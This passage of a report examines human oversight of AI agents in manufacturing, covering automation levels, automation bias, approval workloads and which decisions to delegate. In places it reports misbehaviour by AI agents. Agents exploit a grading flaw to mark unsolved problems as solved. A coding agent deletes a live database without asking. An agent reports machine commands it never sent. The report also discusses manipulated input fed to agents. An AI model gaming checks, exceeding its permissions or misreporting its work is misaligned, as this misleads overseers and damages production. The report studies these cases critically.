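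The spread required a check that honest work couldn't pass and a record other agents could read. A factory can easily have both. Suppose the MES accepts a batch of brackets only with a temperature reading from inside the oven, and the sensor in oven 2 has failed. An honest agent reports the problem, and its batch waits. Another agent copies the reading from the previous batch, and the MES accepts it. Every agent that later reads the batch records can see how to get a batch through.

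### Targets met in letter but not in purpose

Copying a temperature reading is an example of a broader problem. An agent works towards whatever the plant measures, and the measure is only a stand-in for what people want. An agent told to keep the ovens busy could run them half empty, and one told to reduce rejects could send fewer brackets to inspection.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grading software, and the method spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. To a supervisor who watched only the number of solved problems, this would have looked like a sudden breakthrough.

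A performance measure can mislead a supervisor even when nobody cheats, because it leaves something out. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) compared planning programs in a simulated electronics factory. Two programs delivered all 40 monitors on time, but one earned 1,732 units of the simulation's currency and the other 1,766, mainly because the first had bought and stored more material. These were conventional programs and the gap is only about 2%, but a supervisor who looked only at deliveries would have missed it. Agents with conflicting goals can likewise each meet their own target at the plant's expense.

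A target that suddenly becomes easy to meet deserves as much attention from overseers as one the agents miss. Checking the target against a quantity the agents have no reason to influence also helps. For example, if rejects fall while customer complaints rise, something is wrong with the inspections.

### Manipulated input

An agent acts on what it reads, including sensor values, maintenance notes, supplier documents and messages from other agents. Anyone who can alter one of these can influence a machine without having access to its PLC. Language models can also mistake information for instructions, or the reverse, because they receive both as the same kind of text.

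A false figure in a paint supplier's data sheet could lead an agent to bake brackets at the wrong temperature. The operator's screen would correctly show that the oven had reached its target.

The damage can outlast the attack. *The Factory Is Still Running*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about a hypothetical factory, points out that if someone may have falsified process data or inspection records, the manufacturer can be left with working machines and a warehouse full of goods that no customer will accept. Restarting the line doesn't restore the evidence of how it made those goods, so the plant needs measurements that the agents and their input data can't affect.

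### Incidents and responsibility

There appears to be no public record of a factory accident or shutdown caused by a language-model agent. That is weak evidence of safety, since few manufacturers run agents in live production.

The nearest well-known case is from a software company. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been trying to fix a problem with login credentials without asking. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and left no usable backup, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. An MES also depends on a database, and a plant that lost that database might not know which brackets had already been through the oven.

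Crane said the agent had acted with too much autonomy, while others thought the users might have made a mistake. More people could probably be blamed in a factory. Suppose an agent raises the temperature of oven 2 to meet Friday's deadline and ruins a batch. The manager set the deadline, an engineer gave the agent access to the temperature setting, a supplier provided the model, and the supervisor on duty was watching another line. All four made reasonable decisions, but none of them decided to raise the temperature.

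Operators have to find out what happened before anyone takes up the separate question of legal liability. *Beyond Component Testing* argues that people must be able to reconstruct why an agent suggested an industrial intervention. An agent's own explanation is a poor basis for this. In Joo and Kim's three-hour run, the agent's reports suggested that the plant wasn't responding to its commands, but the log kept by conventional software showed that the agent hadn't sent any.

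## How the supervisor's job changes

An operator who runs an oven by hand learns its state by adjusting it. If the temperature keeps falling after they turn it up, they know at once that something is wrong. When an agent makes the adjustments, the operator has to find this out from a screen, an alarm or the agent's own report.

The supervisor's job began to change long before language models. *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025) describes how a single operator may now set up, run and maintain a complex chain of machines. With agents, each person becomes responsible for even more machines and adjusts fewer of them.

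### From operating an oven to auditing an agent

Suppose the operator of oven 2 starts by choosing every temperature. Then the plant installs an agent that proposes temperatures for the operator to approve. A year later the agent sets temperatures itself, and the operator steps in when an alarm sounds. Eventually the operator only sets a goal, such as few rejects at a low energy cost, and inspects a sample of batches each week.

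| Job | What the person still sees | Time to react | Skills they stop practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | The oven, the brackets and the effect of each adjustment | As long as the process allows, from the first odd sign | None |
| Approving proposals | The proposal and the data shown with it | Until the proposal expires or the batch has to start | Working out a setting or a plan from scratch |
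| Watching for exceptions | Alarms, status messages and totals | Whatever is left when the alarm sounds | Routine adjustments, and a feel for what is normal |
| Setting goals and auditing | Reports and samples of finished work | None for the batches already baked | Diagnosing faults and running the oven by hand |

A plant can have all four at once. For example, an agent might handle the ovens alone but need approval to change the paint line.

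Supervisors can easily overestimate how much time they have to react. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe a measure from power grids called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a batch will spoil at 10:20 unless oven 2 has cooled down, and cooling takes 12 minutes, the last time to decide is 10:08. An operator running the oven might notice at 9:50 that it is heating too fast, which leaves 18 minutes to decide. A supervisor who relies on an alarm at 10:05 has three minutes, and needs some of that time to find out what the agent has already tried.

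Railways are exploring the arrangement in the last row of the table. In one version that Mussi and colleagues describe, software detects a delay, reschedules the trains and carries out the new plan. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority and how much delay is acceptable. But to set a sensible limit on delay, supervisors need to know how delays spread through the network, which today's supervisors learned by rerouting trains themselves.

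### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people with whatever was too difficult to automate. In practice, the operator has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

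Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators less prepared to take over. Manual skills fade without practice, so even an experienced operator may no longer be good at manual control after years of watching a screen. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but they don't have that time when an alarm sounds.

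Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

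Much of the later evidence supports this. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from *Human Factors*, the main journal in the field. More automation reduces people's workload, but it also reduces their situation awareness (their understanding of what the system is doing and what it will probably do next) and makes them more likely to miss failures. People who are busy with several tasks also take longer to resume control.

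In a laboratory experiment cited in the review, people felt they were contributing too little when automation greatly outperformed them, and they intervened more often than necessary. So a bored supervisor may do harm by interfering as well as by not paying attention. The review also cites a nuclear power study in which operators supervised automation better when the display showed which automatic systems were running, how they worked and how they affected each other.

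Vu and colleagues wanted to learn about office software, and many of the papers they reviewed deal with driving and flying, so applying the results to a paint shop takes some guesswork.

Language models change one part of Bainbridge's argument. A supervisor can now ask "What have you done to oven 2 since six o'clock, and why?" and get an answer in seconds. In 1983 they would have had to piece the answer together from charts. But the answer has to come from the control system's log, because an agent can report changes it never made, as Joo and Kim's agent did.

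### Ten levels of automation

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automated work into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each type to a different degree. For example, software might read every oven sensor automatically but leave the choice of temperature entirely to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, excessive trust in the system and loss of skills.

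The model's best-known part is a ten-level scale for the choice of action, reproduced in Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). The table applies the scale to oven 2.

| Level | What the computer does | Oven 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator chooses a temperature |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every temperature the paint allows |
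| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists 180, 185 and 190 degrees |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests 185 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sets 185 after the operator confirms |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It sets 185 in 30 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It sets 185 and reports the change |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The change appears only if someone looks it up |
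| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | The agent chooses which changes to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No one can intervene |

At Level 5, the system waits for the operator's approval before it acts. At Level 6, it treats silence as approval, so a proposed setting of 185 degrees can take effect while the operator is away fetching more paint.

The level numbers are not fully standard. Vu and colleagues describe the same model as running from Level 0 to Level 9, with a hypothetical Level 10. A plant that orders "Level 7 automation" should therefore specify what it expects the software to do.

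The scale also has gaps that matter for language-model agents. It describes who chooses an action, but not who interprets the goal. An agent that asks permission for every temperature is at Level 5, even if it has decided without telling anyone that "urgent" matters more than "cheap". The scale also covers only a single decision, not how many decisions the person has to make.

### One approval a minute

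If a supervisor oversees six production lines and the agent on each line asks for ten approvals an hour, the supervisor gets 60 requests an hour, or one a minute. If each takes a minute to check, the supervisor has no time left to walk over to an oven, answer the phone or help a new colleague.

Even that assumes requests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random times and each takes exactly one minute, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait.

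| Lines | Requests per hour | Minutes spent checking | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | Keeps growing |

So the supervisor falls behind well before the sixth line is added. Ovens stand idle while agents wait for an answer, and the obvious way to catch up is to check less.

Checking less would also seem reasonable to the supervisor. Over an eight-hour shift, the supervisor receives 480 requests. If 98% of the proposals are right, about ten are wrong, or one every 50 minutes. Someone who approves everything unread will be correct 98% of the time and will have no queue. A manager who looks only at the approval records could easily mistake this person for the best supervisor in the plant. In effect, the agents are working at Level 7, although the procedure still specifies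 Level 5.

One minute is only an assumption, since small changes take a few seconds to check and long plans take much longer. Combining requests saves more time than checking them faster. If the supervisor approves "180 to 190 degrees for all thick brackets today", that decision might replace ten. The supervisor then has to watch for exceptions within that range. This is worthwhile if the attention saved outweighs the harm an unnoticed error would do.

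### Alarm handling in a simulated control room

Control-room operators have faced overload for decades, mostly because of alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of operator support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

The researchers split them into four equal groups. The first had no special support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had its written procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI tool that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and listed the steps to take. The tool was a conventional decision aid, not a language model.

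Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed. In the next, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The operator had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the plant was expected to need to repair the cooling.

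The table shows the main statistically significant differences between each group and the one before it, for the 87 participants in the analysis.

| Support added | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor overheats, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures, but less accurate adjustments |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor results, but also fewer excellent ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
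| AI tool | Fewer alarms, faster recovery | Fewer alarms, faster recovery, more accurate adjustments | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI tool clearly helped with the two easier faults. It made no detectable difference to plant outcomes in the alarm flood, where operators needed help most. The alarm filter, a much simpler technology, did reduce failures there.

The tool's benefit was mostly speed. Amazu and colleagues graded overall performance in the easier scenarios by how quickly participants recovered the plant. The share of participants who failed to regain control of the plant did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the tool in any scenario, but with only 21 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

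The tool may have done little in the flood because keeping a hot reactor stable for 18 minutes takes continuous judgement, and a list of steps is less useful for that. When the nitrogen supply fails, the operator needs to know the right step, and the tool provides it. If so, AI advice is least helpful in the kind of situation a plant still employs an operator to handle. The students also had few skills to lose, so the experiment can't show what years of relying on the tool would do to an experienced operator.

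### Who follows wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking. Researchers measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and the researchers told participants it was from either an AI system or other people. The researchers had made up the predictions, and exactly half were wrong.

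With the AI label, participants' answers matched the correct predictions on 30.5 of 40 faces and the wrong ones on 17.9 of 40. People in an earlier study who received no advice judged 67% of faces correctly, which would mean about 13 errors in 40. By that comparison, the wrong predictions caused roughly five extra errors, and the correct ones prevented nearly four.

The AI label made little difference. When the same predictions were labelled as coming from people, participants' answers matched an average of 16.7 of the 40 wrong ones, and the overall difference between the two groups was not significant. People may be inclined to follow advice whoever gives it. Participants who said they always used the predictions were 8 percentage points less accurate than those who said they ignored them.

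These people had no expertise in spotting fake faces and earned £5 however well they did. A furnace operator who has to explain a ruined batch to the shift leader is in a very different position, and the difference seems to matter. Ziadeh and Knoche compared 13 studies of AI advice, nine of which found automation bias. In the four that did not, experts were doing tasks from their own jobs. The evidence of bias was clearest among paid online workers, who judged things like whether a criminal would reoffend, and among experts doing tasks unrelated to their work. The studies that found bias among experts doing their own work had much weaker evidence.

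The tally may not be exact, because the subgroups of the nine studies add up to ten. The comparison also can't separate the effects of expertise and motivation, or distinguish either from the effect of task difficulty, since many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future. Few experts in such studies face a new decision every minute. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on AI when a task is complex or tiring.

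Still, the pattern is plausible and mostly good news for factories, where the people checking an agent usually know the process. Experts notice bad advice because they can work out the answer themselves, but this protection wears off, since an operator who spends five years approving the temperatures an agent proposes gets little practice at it. A study of today's operators would probably find less automation bias than one of the people who replace them.

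### Does conversation make checking easier?

Most of this evidence concerns aids that display a label, a number or a list of steps. A language model can also give reasons and answer questions.

A good explanation from the system could make the supervisor's checking worse. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that overreliance often begins before people weigh the AI's advice. People can keep only a few possible explanations in mind, especially under time pressure, and the first one they hear influences what they look for next.

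Suppose rejects from oven 2 are rising. The oven could be too cold, the paint too thick, the brackets damp or the temperature sensor drifting. The agent writes: "Rejects rose because the oven is running 5 degrees too cold. I suggest raising the temperature." The operator checks the display, sees a reading 5 degrees below target and approves the change. But a drifting sensor could give the same reading, and the operator never considered that possibility.

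On this account, telling operators to trust the agent less won't help much, because the operator in the example wasn't especially trusting. Pham and colleagues recommend that people form their own judgement, and think of at least one alternative, before they see the AI's advice. They cite earlier experiments in which making people decide first reduced overreliance. They also suggest explanations that compare possibilities, so the agent could add, "A drifting sensor would look the same. A hand-held thermometer would tell them apart."

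The article is a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment. Following its advice also takes time that a supervisor with 60 requests an hour doesn't have. The advice suits a few important decisions, such as whether to restart a line after a fault.

Conversation also has advantages. Ziadeh and Knoche found several studies in which people analysing data felt less mental strain with a conversational tool than with conventional software. Experts asked how the software had reached a result, while lay users tended to accept the result without asking. So a dialogue can help people check results if they know what to ask. But if conversation takes less effort, people might spend the time they save on checking or might check less, and these studies don't show which.

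Pearson and colleagues point out that people judge each other partly by pauses, hesitation and rephrasing, which AI output usually lacks. When an apprentice says "I think it's the, um, heater?", the supervisor can tell that the diagnosis needs checking. An agent, however, can write the same fluent sentence whether or not it has read the sensor.

Studies of language models in factories have mostly asked staff for their opinions, which don't show how well supervisors check what a model writes. A direct test would give two groups of supervisors the same faulty proposals, one group in a conversation and the other on an ordinary screen, and count the errors each group caught.

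### What factory workers say

The most detailed of these studies come from Delft University of Technology. For *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years trying out four assistants at two European detergent factories, where two operators usually run each line. They collected 251 comments from 40 operators, managers and technicians. The first assistant was a researcher pretending to be software. The later ones used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

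The assistants helped operators find and record solutions to production problems but could not control the machines. The results therefore show how staff feel about an assistant that gives advice, and staff may feel differently about one that controls machines.

Many participants found the assistants useful, particularly for beginners. One estimated that each team lost about half an hour a day to problems that someone had already solved. But participants wanted the assistant to remain a support tool, with operators as "the main actor in the work".

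Managers and operators disagreed about how to do the work well. Managers hoped that everyone would follow a single best practice. One experienced operator replied that the team always adjusts to the product and the condition of the line, and that everyone has their own techniques. This disagreement would grow if an agent controlled the machines. If the agent learned the managers' standard settings, operators would stop practising those adjustments.

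A manager also warned that inadequate answers would put people at risk, a serious concern in a factory full of chemicals. A smaller study, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (2024), reports the same worry from nine staff, along with a preference for asking a human expert when one is available. These nine are almost certainly the second factory's group from the larger study, because they match it in role and gender and several of their remarks are identical. The smaller study is therefore not independent confirmation.

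Some operators objected to being watched. One version of the assistant used cameras to track where people stood, so that it could suggest the right machine. The workers' council had approved the cameras, but one operator refused to take part and someone put a sticker over a lens. Other research on oversight also relies on monitoring operators. Amazu and colleagues used simulator logs, such as which alarms a participant acknowledged and which screens they opened, to predict whether that person would handle a fault successfully. A plant could use such predictions to send help in time, but its operators might well object to this monitoring too.

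Operators at the factories also often skipped the existing system for reporting problems and told the researchers it was unreliable. They wanted conversations with the assistant to be as short as possible, while managers wanted every detail. A plant that expects supervisors to give a reason for each override should probably ask for only a few words and show supervisors that someone uses them.

### The role researchers give to people

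Factory staff want to remain the main actor, but most research systems give them a smaller role. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a review published by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim in April 2026, covers 180 studies, 76 of which applied a language model or similar AI in manufacturing. It concludes that operators typically act as "prompt-givers or passive supervisors", who type a request at the start or watch at the end and have little part in the decisions in between. The studies rarely explain how a person's judgement should affect the system's reasoning, or how the system should learn from corrections.

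The review left out conference papers, where much work on language models first appears, so it may have missed some better designs. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues propose their own structure, which gives people a larger role, but they describe it as a way to organise research, not a tested system.

In their count by subject, monitoring and control is the largest group, with 21 papers, while training and education has six. Bainbridge's argument suggests that this balance is wrong, since the more the software monitors and controls, the more training its supervisors need. She proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Many of the new systems already include a digital twin that could serve as the simulator. The operator of oven 2 could practise for 20 minutes a week on a simulated oven with a drifting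 sensor, first without the agent and then with an agent that confidently misdiagnoses the fault as a heater problem.

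## Deciding which decisions to delegate

A supervisor who gets 60 proposals an hour can't check them all properly, so the plant has to let agents make some decisions alone. It can set permissions separately for each kind of decision. For example, the agent for oven 2 might open maintenance tickets without approval, need approval to move an order, and have no access to the oven's safety limit.

### Capability and authority

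An agent that is able to make a decision still needs the authority to make it. For example, a new engineer may be able to work out a better safety limit for oven 2, but needs someone else's signature to change it.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) also separates authority from autonomy. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that may reschedule any order but asks the planner every time has a lot of authority but little autonomy.

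*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor who approves all of an agent's proposals for an oven without reading them keeps formal authority over the oven, but the agent has real authority. A plant can therefore delegate a decision without anyone choosing to. Only 14 of the 120 papers that Espinal Maya reviewed on people working with AI dealt with who should hold decision authority.

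Permission for one task shouldn't carry over to another. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act through people's online accounts, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to compare products but not pay for them. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to read an oven's temperature shouldn't automatically be allowed to set it.

### Three frameworks and what they leave out

*Industrial Agentic AI* sorts industrial agents into five capability levels.

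| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, summarises data and runs calculations on request | Set the objectives and make the final decisions |
| 2. Task execution | Completes a well-defined task with several steps | Step in when something unexpected happens |
| 3. Scenario expertise | Handles a whole field, such as fault diagnosis or scheduling | Generally confirm safety-critical operations and decisions with serious consequences |
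| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several processes, machines and software systems | Supervise major failures, high-risk operations and anything beyond the agent's authorised limits |
| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge and strategies | Set constraints and govern the changes |

The scale ranks agents by capability, so a plant can't use it to decide what to let them do. A Level 4 agent could run the whole bracket plant, or it could send all its suggestions to a planner. The right-hand column also doesn't specify who confirms an operation, what they see, how long they have, or how many requests they can handle.

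Trumpler and colleagues measure autonomy from an agent's log. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent created, and the consultation rate is the share on which it consulted someone. The autonomy score is w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate), where the two weights add to 1. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, creates 60 of them and consults someone on 20. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. It would get the same score whether those 20 consultations concerned safety limits or the wording of tickets.

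The test of the score used 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from each other with delays. As the score rose, the distributor's costs fell and the retailer's increased, while the other two companies showed no reliable effect. But the simulated user approved every request, so these differences cannot come from a person catching mistakes. The score also does not distinguish between a supervisor who checks requests and one who approves them all unread.

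The agents also deferred to users less than their instructions suggested. The instructions ranged from keeping the user in charge at all times to letting the user only watch, yet most autonomy scores were high, with a mean of 0.83. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may not fully control autonomy. To make an agent ask first, a plant should therefore withhold permission to act without approval instead of relying on the prompt.

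*Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) sets six conditions for a factory coordinated by agents. The agents must interpret goals in ordinary language, plan far ahead, operate machines and other tools, negotiate with each other and learn from earlier work. The sixth condition requires that people can override, audit and take over decisions at well-defined points, but it sets no standard for how well these mechanisms work. A plant with a stop button might meet this condition even if its alarms always reached the supervisor too late.

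Zhang argues that however capable agents become, people should still set objectives, decide how far to trust the agents and audit results, because someone has to be accountable. In Zhang's example factory, supervisors must approve any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. The paper doesn't explain how to set that threshold.

### Criteria for delegating a decision

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists 11 characteristics of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it. Five questions probably matter most for a factory, and four of them correspond to items on that list.

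The size of the possible harm depends on the worst plausible error, not the usual one. An overheating oven usually spoils some paint, but it could also start a fire.

A decision is reversible only if its effects can be undone, which is harder than undoing the command. For example, an operator can reset a temperature in a second but cannot restore paint that the heat has already burnt.

When a decision is due too soon for a person to approve it, a language model may also be too slow. A programmable logic controller (PLC) should make any decision due within two seconds, following a rule written in advance.

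Someone also has to be able to check the result. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of agents in software development, concludes that companies adopt agents mainly where they can verify the output. Programmers can run a test and see within minutes whether the code works, while the bracket plant may find out only after a year that its paint flakes.

Familiarity means the agent has handled similar situations before. A new paint, a replaced sensor or a half-empty oven can make an ordinary decision unfamiliar.

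The table applies the five criteria to the bracket plant. Its last row is a suggestion, and another plant could reasonably delegate different decisions.

| | Maintenance ticket | Schedule change | Temperature setpoint | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A wasted visit by a technician | Late orders and penalties | A ruined batch | Fire or injury |
| Can the plant undo it? | Yes | Until staff start preparing the jobs | Not once the paint has hardened | The number, but not an injury |
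| Time available | Hours | Minutes to days | Minutes | Days or weeks |
| Can anyone check the result? | The technician sees the machine | Software checks the constraints, and a planner judges the purpose | A sensor shows the temperature at once, but paint tests take longer | Only through engineering analysis, or in an emergency |
| Is it familiar? | Usually | Usually, except after breakdowns | For known paints and brackets | Rarely |
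| Agent's authority | Opens tickets alone | Moves jobs alone if they aren't commitments and no order becomes late | Changes the temperature alone within an approved range | None, though it may draft a request for an engineer |

Whether to delegate a decision can depend on small details. For example, a plant might let the agent open tickets but not close them, because opening an unnecessary ticket wastes an hour, while closing a necessary one could leave a faulty heater in use. The plant also has to limit the total effect of many small decisions, since an agent that may raise the temperature by 2 degrees could do so ten times in a row.

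*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) turns such criteria into a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and either hands the decision over or does nothing outside it. It isn't always certain whether an action falls inside, so the agent may act only if the probability that it does is high enough. The required probability rises with the severity of the action, and might be 90% for a ticket and 99.9% for a temperature change. That probability is hard to estimate, and a model's own confidence is a poor guide. For example, GPT-5's output showed no uncertainty when it sped up a motor that it should have slowed down.

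### When review pays

Human approval takes time, so it should be weighed against the losses it prevents. In a simple illustrative model, let p be the share of an agent's proposals that are wrong, q the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L the average loss from an error that gets through. Review then prevents an average loss of p × q × L per decision, and is worthwhile when this amount exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

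Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, each error costs €20,000 and each review costs €50. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × €20,000 = €240 per decision. A reviewer who catches only 10% prevents an average loss of €40, which is less than the review costs.

| | Average loss from errors | Cost of review | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €400 | €0 | €400 |
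| Reviewer catches 10% | €360 | €50 | €410 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | €160 | €50 | €210 |

A manager with a weak reviewer could save €10 per decision by dropping the review, but the plant would still lose €400 per decision to errors. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 60% would save €200 per decision. A weak review is therefore a reason to improve the checking, for example by sending the supervisor fewer requests or adding a second temperature reading. If nothing raises the catch rate, the plant can take the decision back from the agent or reduce the possible loss, perhaps by baking a small test batch first.

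Under the same model and error rate, review by someone who catches 60% of errors pays for itself only if an error costs more than about €4,170. An unnecessary maintenance ticket costs far less, so occasionally checking a few tickets is enough.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. In NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), a manager at GE Appliances says that halting one assembly line can cost $300 to $500 a minute. At that rate, a two-minute stop for each review would cost $600 to $1,000, far more than the €240 that even the good reviewer saves. The agent should therefore ask well before the line needs the answer. Tomašev and colleagues say that closely monitoring high-stakes work can cost more than having a person do it.

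An average loss is a poor basis for decisions that could kill someone, so the model shouldn't be used to decide who may change a safety limit. The model's inputs also affect each other. As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers may pay less attention and catch a smaller share of them.

### What companies delegate in 2026

Manufacturers have published little about what their agents may decide. GE Appliances managers gave the clearest account, to NPR. At a plant in Georgia, the system uses cameras to check for mistakes such as the wrong gasket on an oven. When it detects one, it stops that part of the line and plays loud music to call staff. AI also warns managers when a motor is running hot, and the plant then schedules a repair.

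The system can therefore stop part of the line on its own, but people fix the problem. This division fits the criteria well. An unnecessary stop costs money, but staff can restart the line and check the gasket themselves. The cameras appear to use image recognition rather than a language model, so the case is better evidence of what a manufacturer is willing to delegate than of what language models can do.

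Other user reports concern advice or software. In *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), a feature published by Microsoft, an engineering assistant at Rockwell's Singapore site describes having to search hundreds of pages of a manual for an error code. Technicians there now have an AI assistant to help with such faults. Rockwell is the user here, but it also sells industrial automation.

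Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies regularly used only AI assistants, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had people coordinating several agents. None let agents build or maintain complete software alone. Four companies had experimented with more advanced uses but hadn't made them routine. Participants trusted human review most, but it also limited how much work agents could do. One company under safety regulation required two people to review code.

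The participants were more familiar with AI than most, so other companies may be even more cautious. If companies hesitate to delegate work on code, which they can test before anyone uses it, they have more reason to hesitate to delegate control of an oven.

Vendors describe more ambitious systems, though their examples mostly stop short of letting an agent control a machine.

- NVIDIA (2026) offers a design for a "factory manager agent" in which developers define the decisions that an operator must review. At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, it says, agents simulate ways to fit in rush orders. NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by up to 20%, which describes its potential and not a measured average.
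- IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, which the software company HighByte sponsored, describes two HighByte customers. At the drug maker Bayer, an agent retrieves production reports that staff once had to enter a clean room to get. The eye-care company Alcon uses HighByte's software for predictive maintenance and quality monitoring. Both accounts come from HighByte, and in neither does an agent change a machine setting.
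- Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated an agent in December that writes PLC code and gets only the access it needs for an approved task.

TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI in fabbrica* ("AI agents in the factory") cites the World Manufacturing Report 2026, in which more than 60% of manufacturing executives planned to introduce agents within two years, but fewer than 20% had already done so. Those figures don't show how much authority the agents have.

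### Step by step, or advice only?

Manufacturers can widen an agent's authority as it proves reliable. Sight Machine, which was still previewing its agents in April 2026, says manufacturers can do this at their own pace. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, "justified delegation", under which an agent should get only tasks for which it can demonstrate competence, stay within its authority, provide evidence of results and side effects, and return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. The oven agent would have to choose good temperatures and leave the oven in a safe condition when a sensor breaks.

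Organisations must also be able to reduce an agent's authority. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, warns that pressure to be productive leads organisations to delegate more and more. It recommends a register of what the team has delegated, why, and how well it has gone. Taking authority back should be a routine decision without stigma. In the bracket plant, the agent might have to go back to asking before it acts if two batches are ruined in a month.

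Others would keep agents in an advisory role. TechTarget argues that their near-term value lies in coordinating the work around machines, such as checking stock before a repair or finding a technician. A wrong decision about a machine can injure someone, and many companies can't yet prove that their agents are reliable. HighByte's product has a fully autonomous mode, but its chief technology officer, Aron Semle, told IIoT World, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."

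The same article argues that a language model asked the same question a thousand times will give at least one different and probably wrong answer. Whether an error rate of 0.1% justifies reviewing every decision depends on how much an error would cost. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would prevent an average loss of €12 per decision if each error cost €20,000, but €600 if each error ruined a batch of medicine worth €1 million. The argument for reviewing every decision is therefore much stronger for Bayer than for the bracket plant.

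A plant may also have reason to leave some decisions to people even when the agent is better at them. Espinal Maya cites an economic model in which delegating to AI weakens employees' incentive to develop their own judgement, which the plant may need when the agent fails. But limiting the agent to advice protects the plant only if people have time to consider that advice.

Both sides would start by having the system give advice. They disagree about whether a good record of advice should ever be enough to let it make decisions, which depends on what such a record can prove.

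### How much a good record proves

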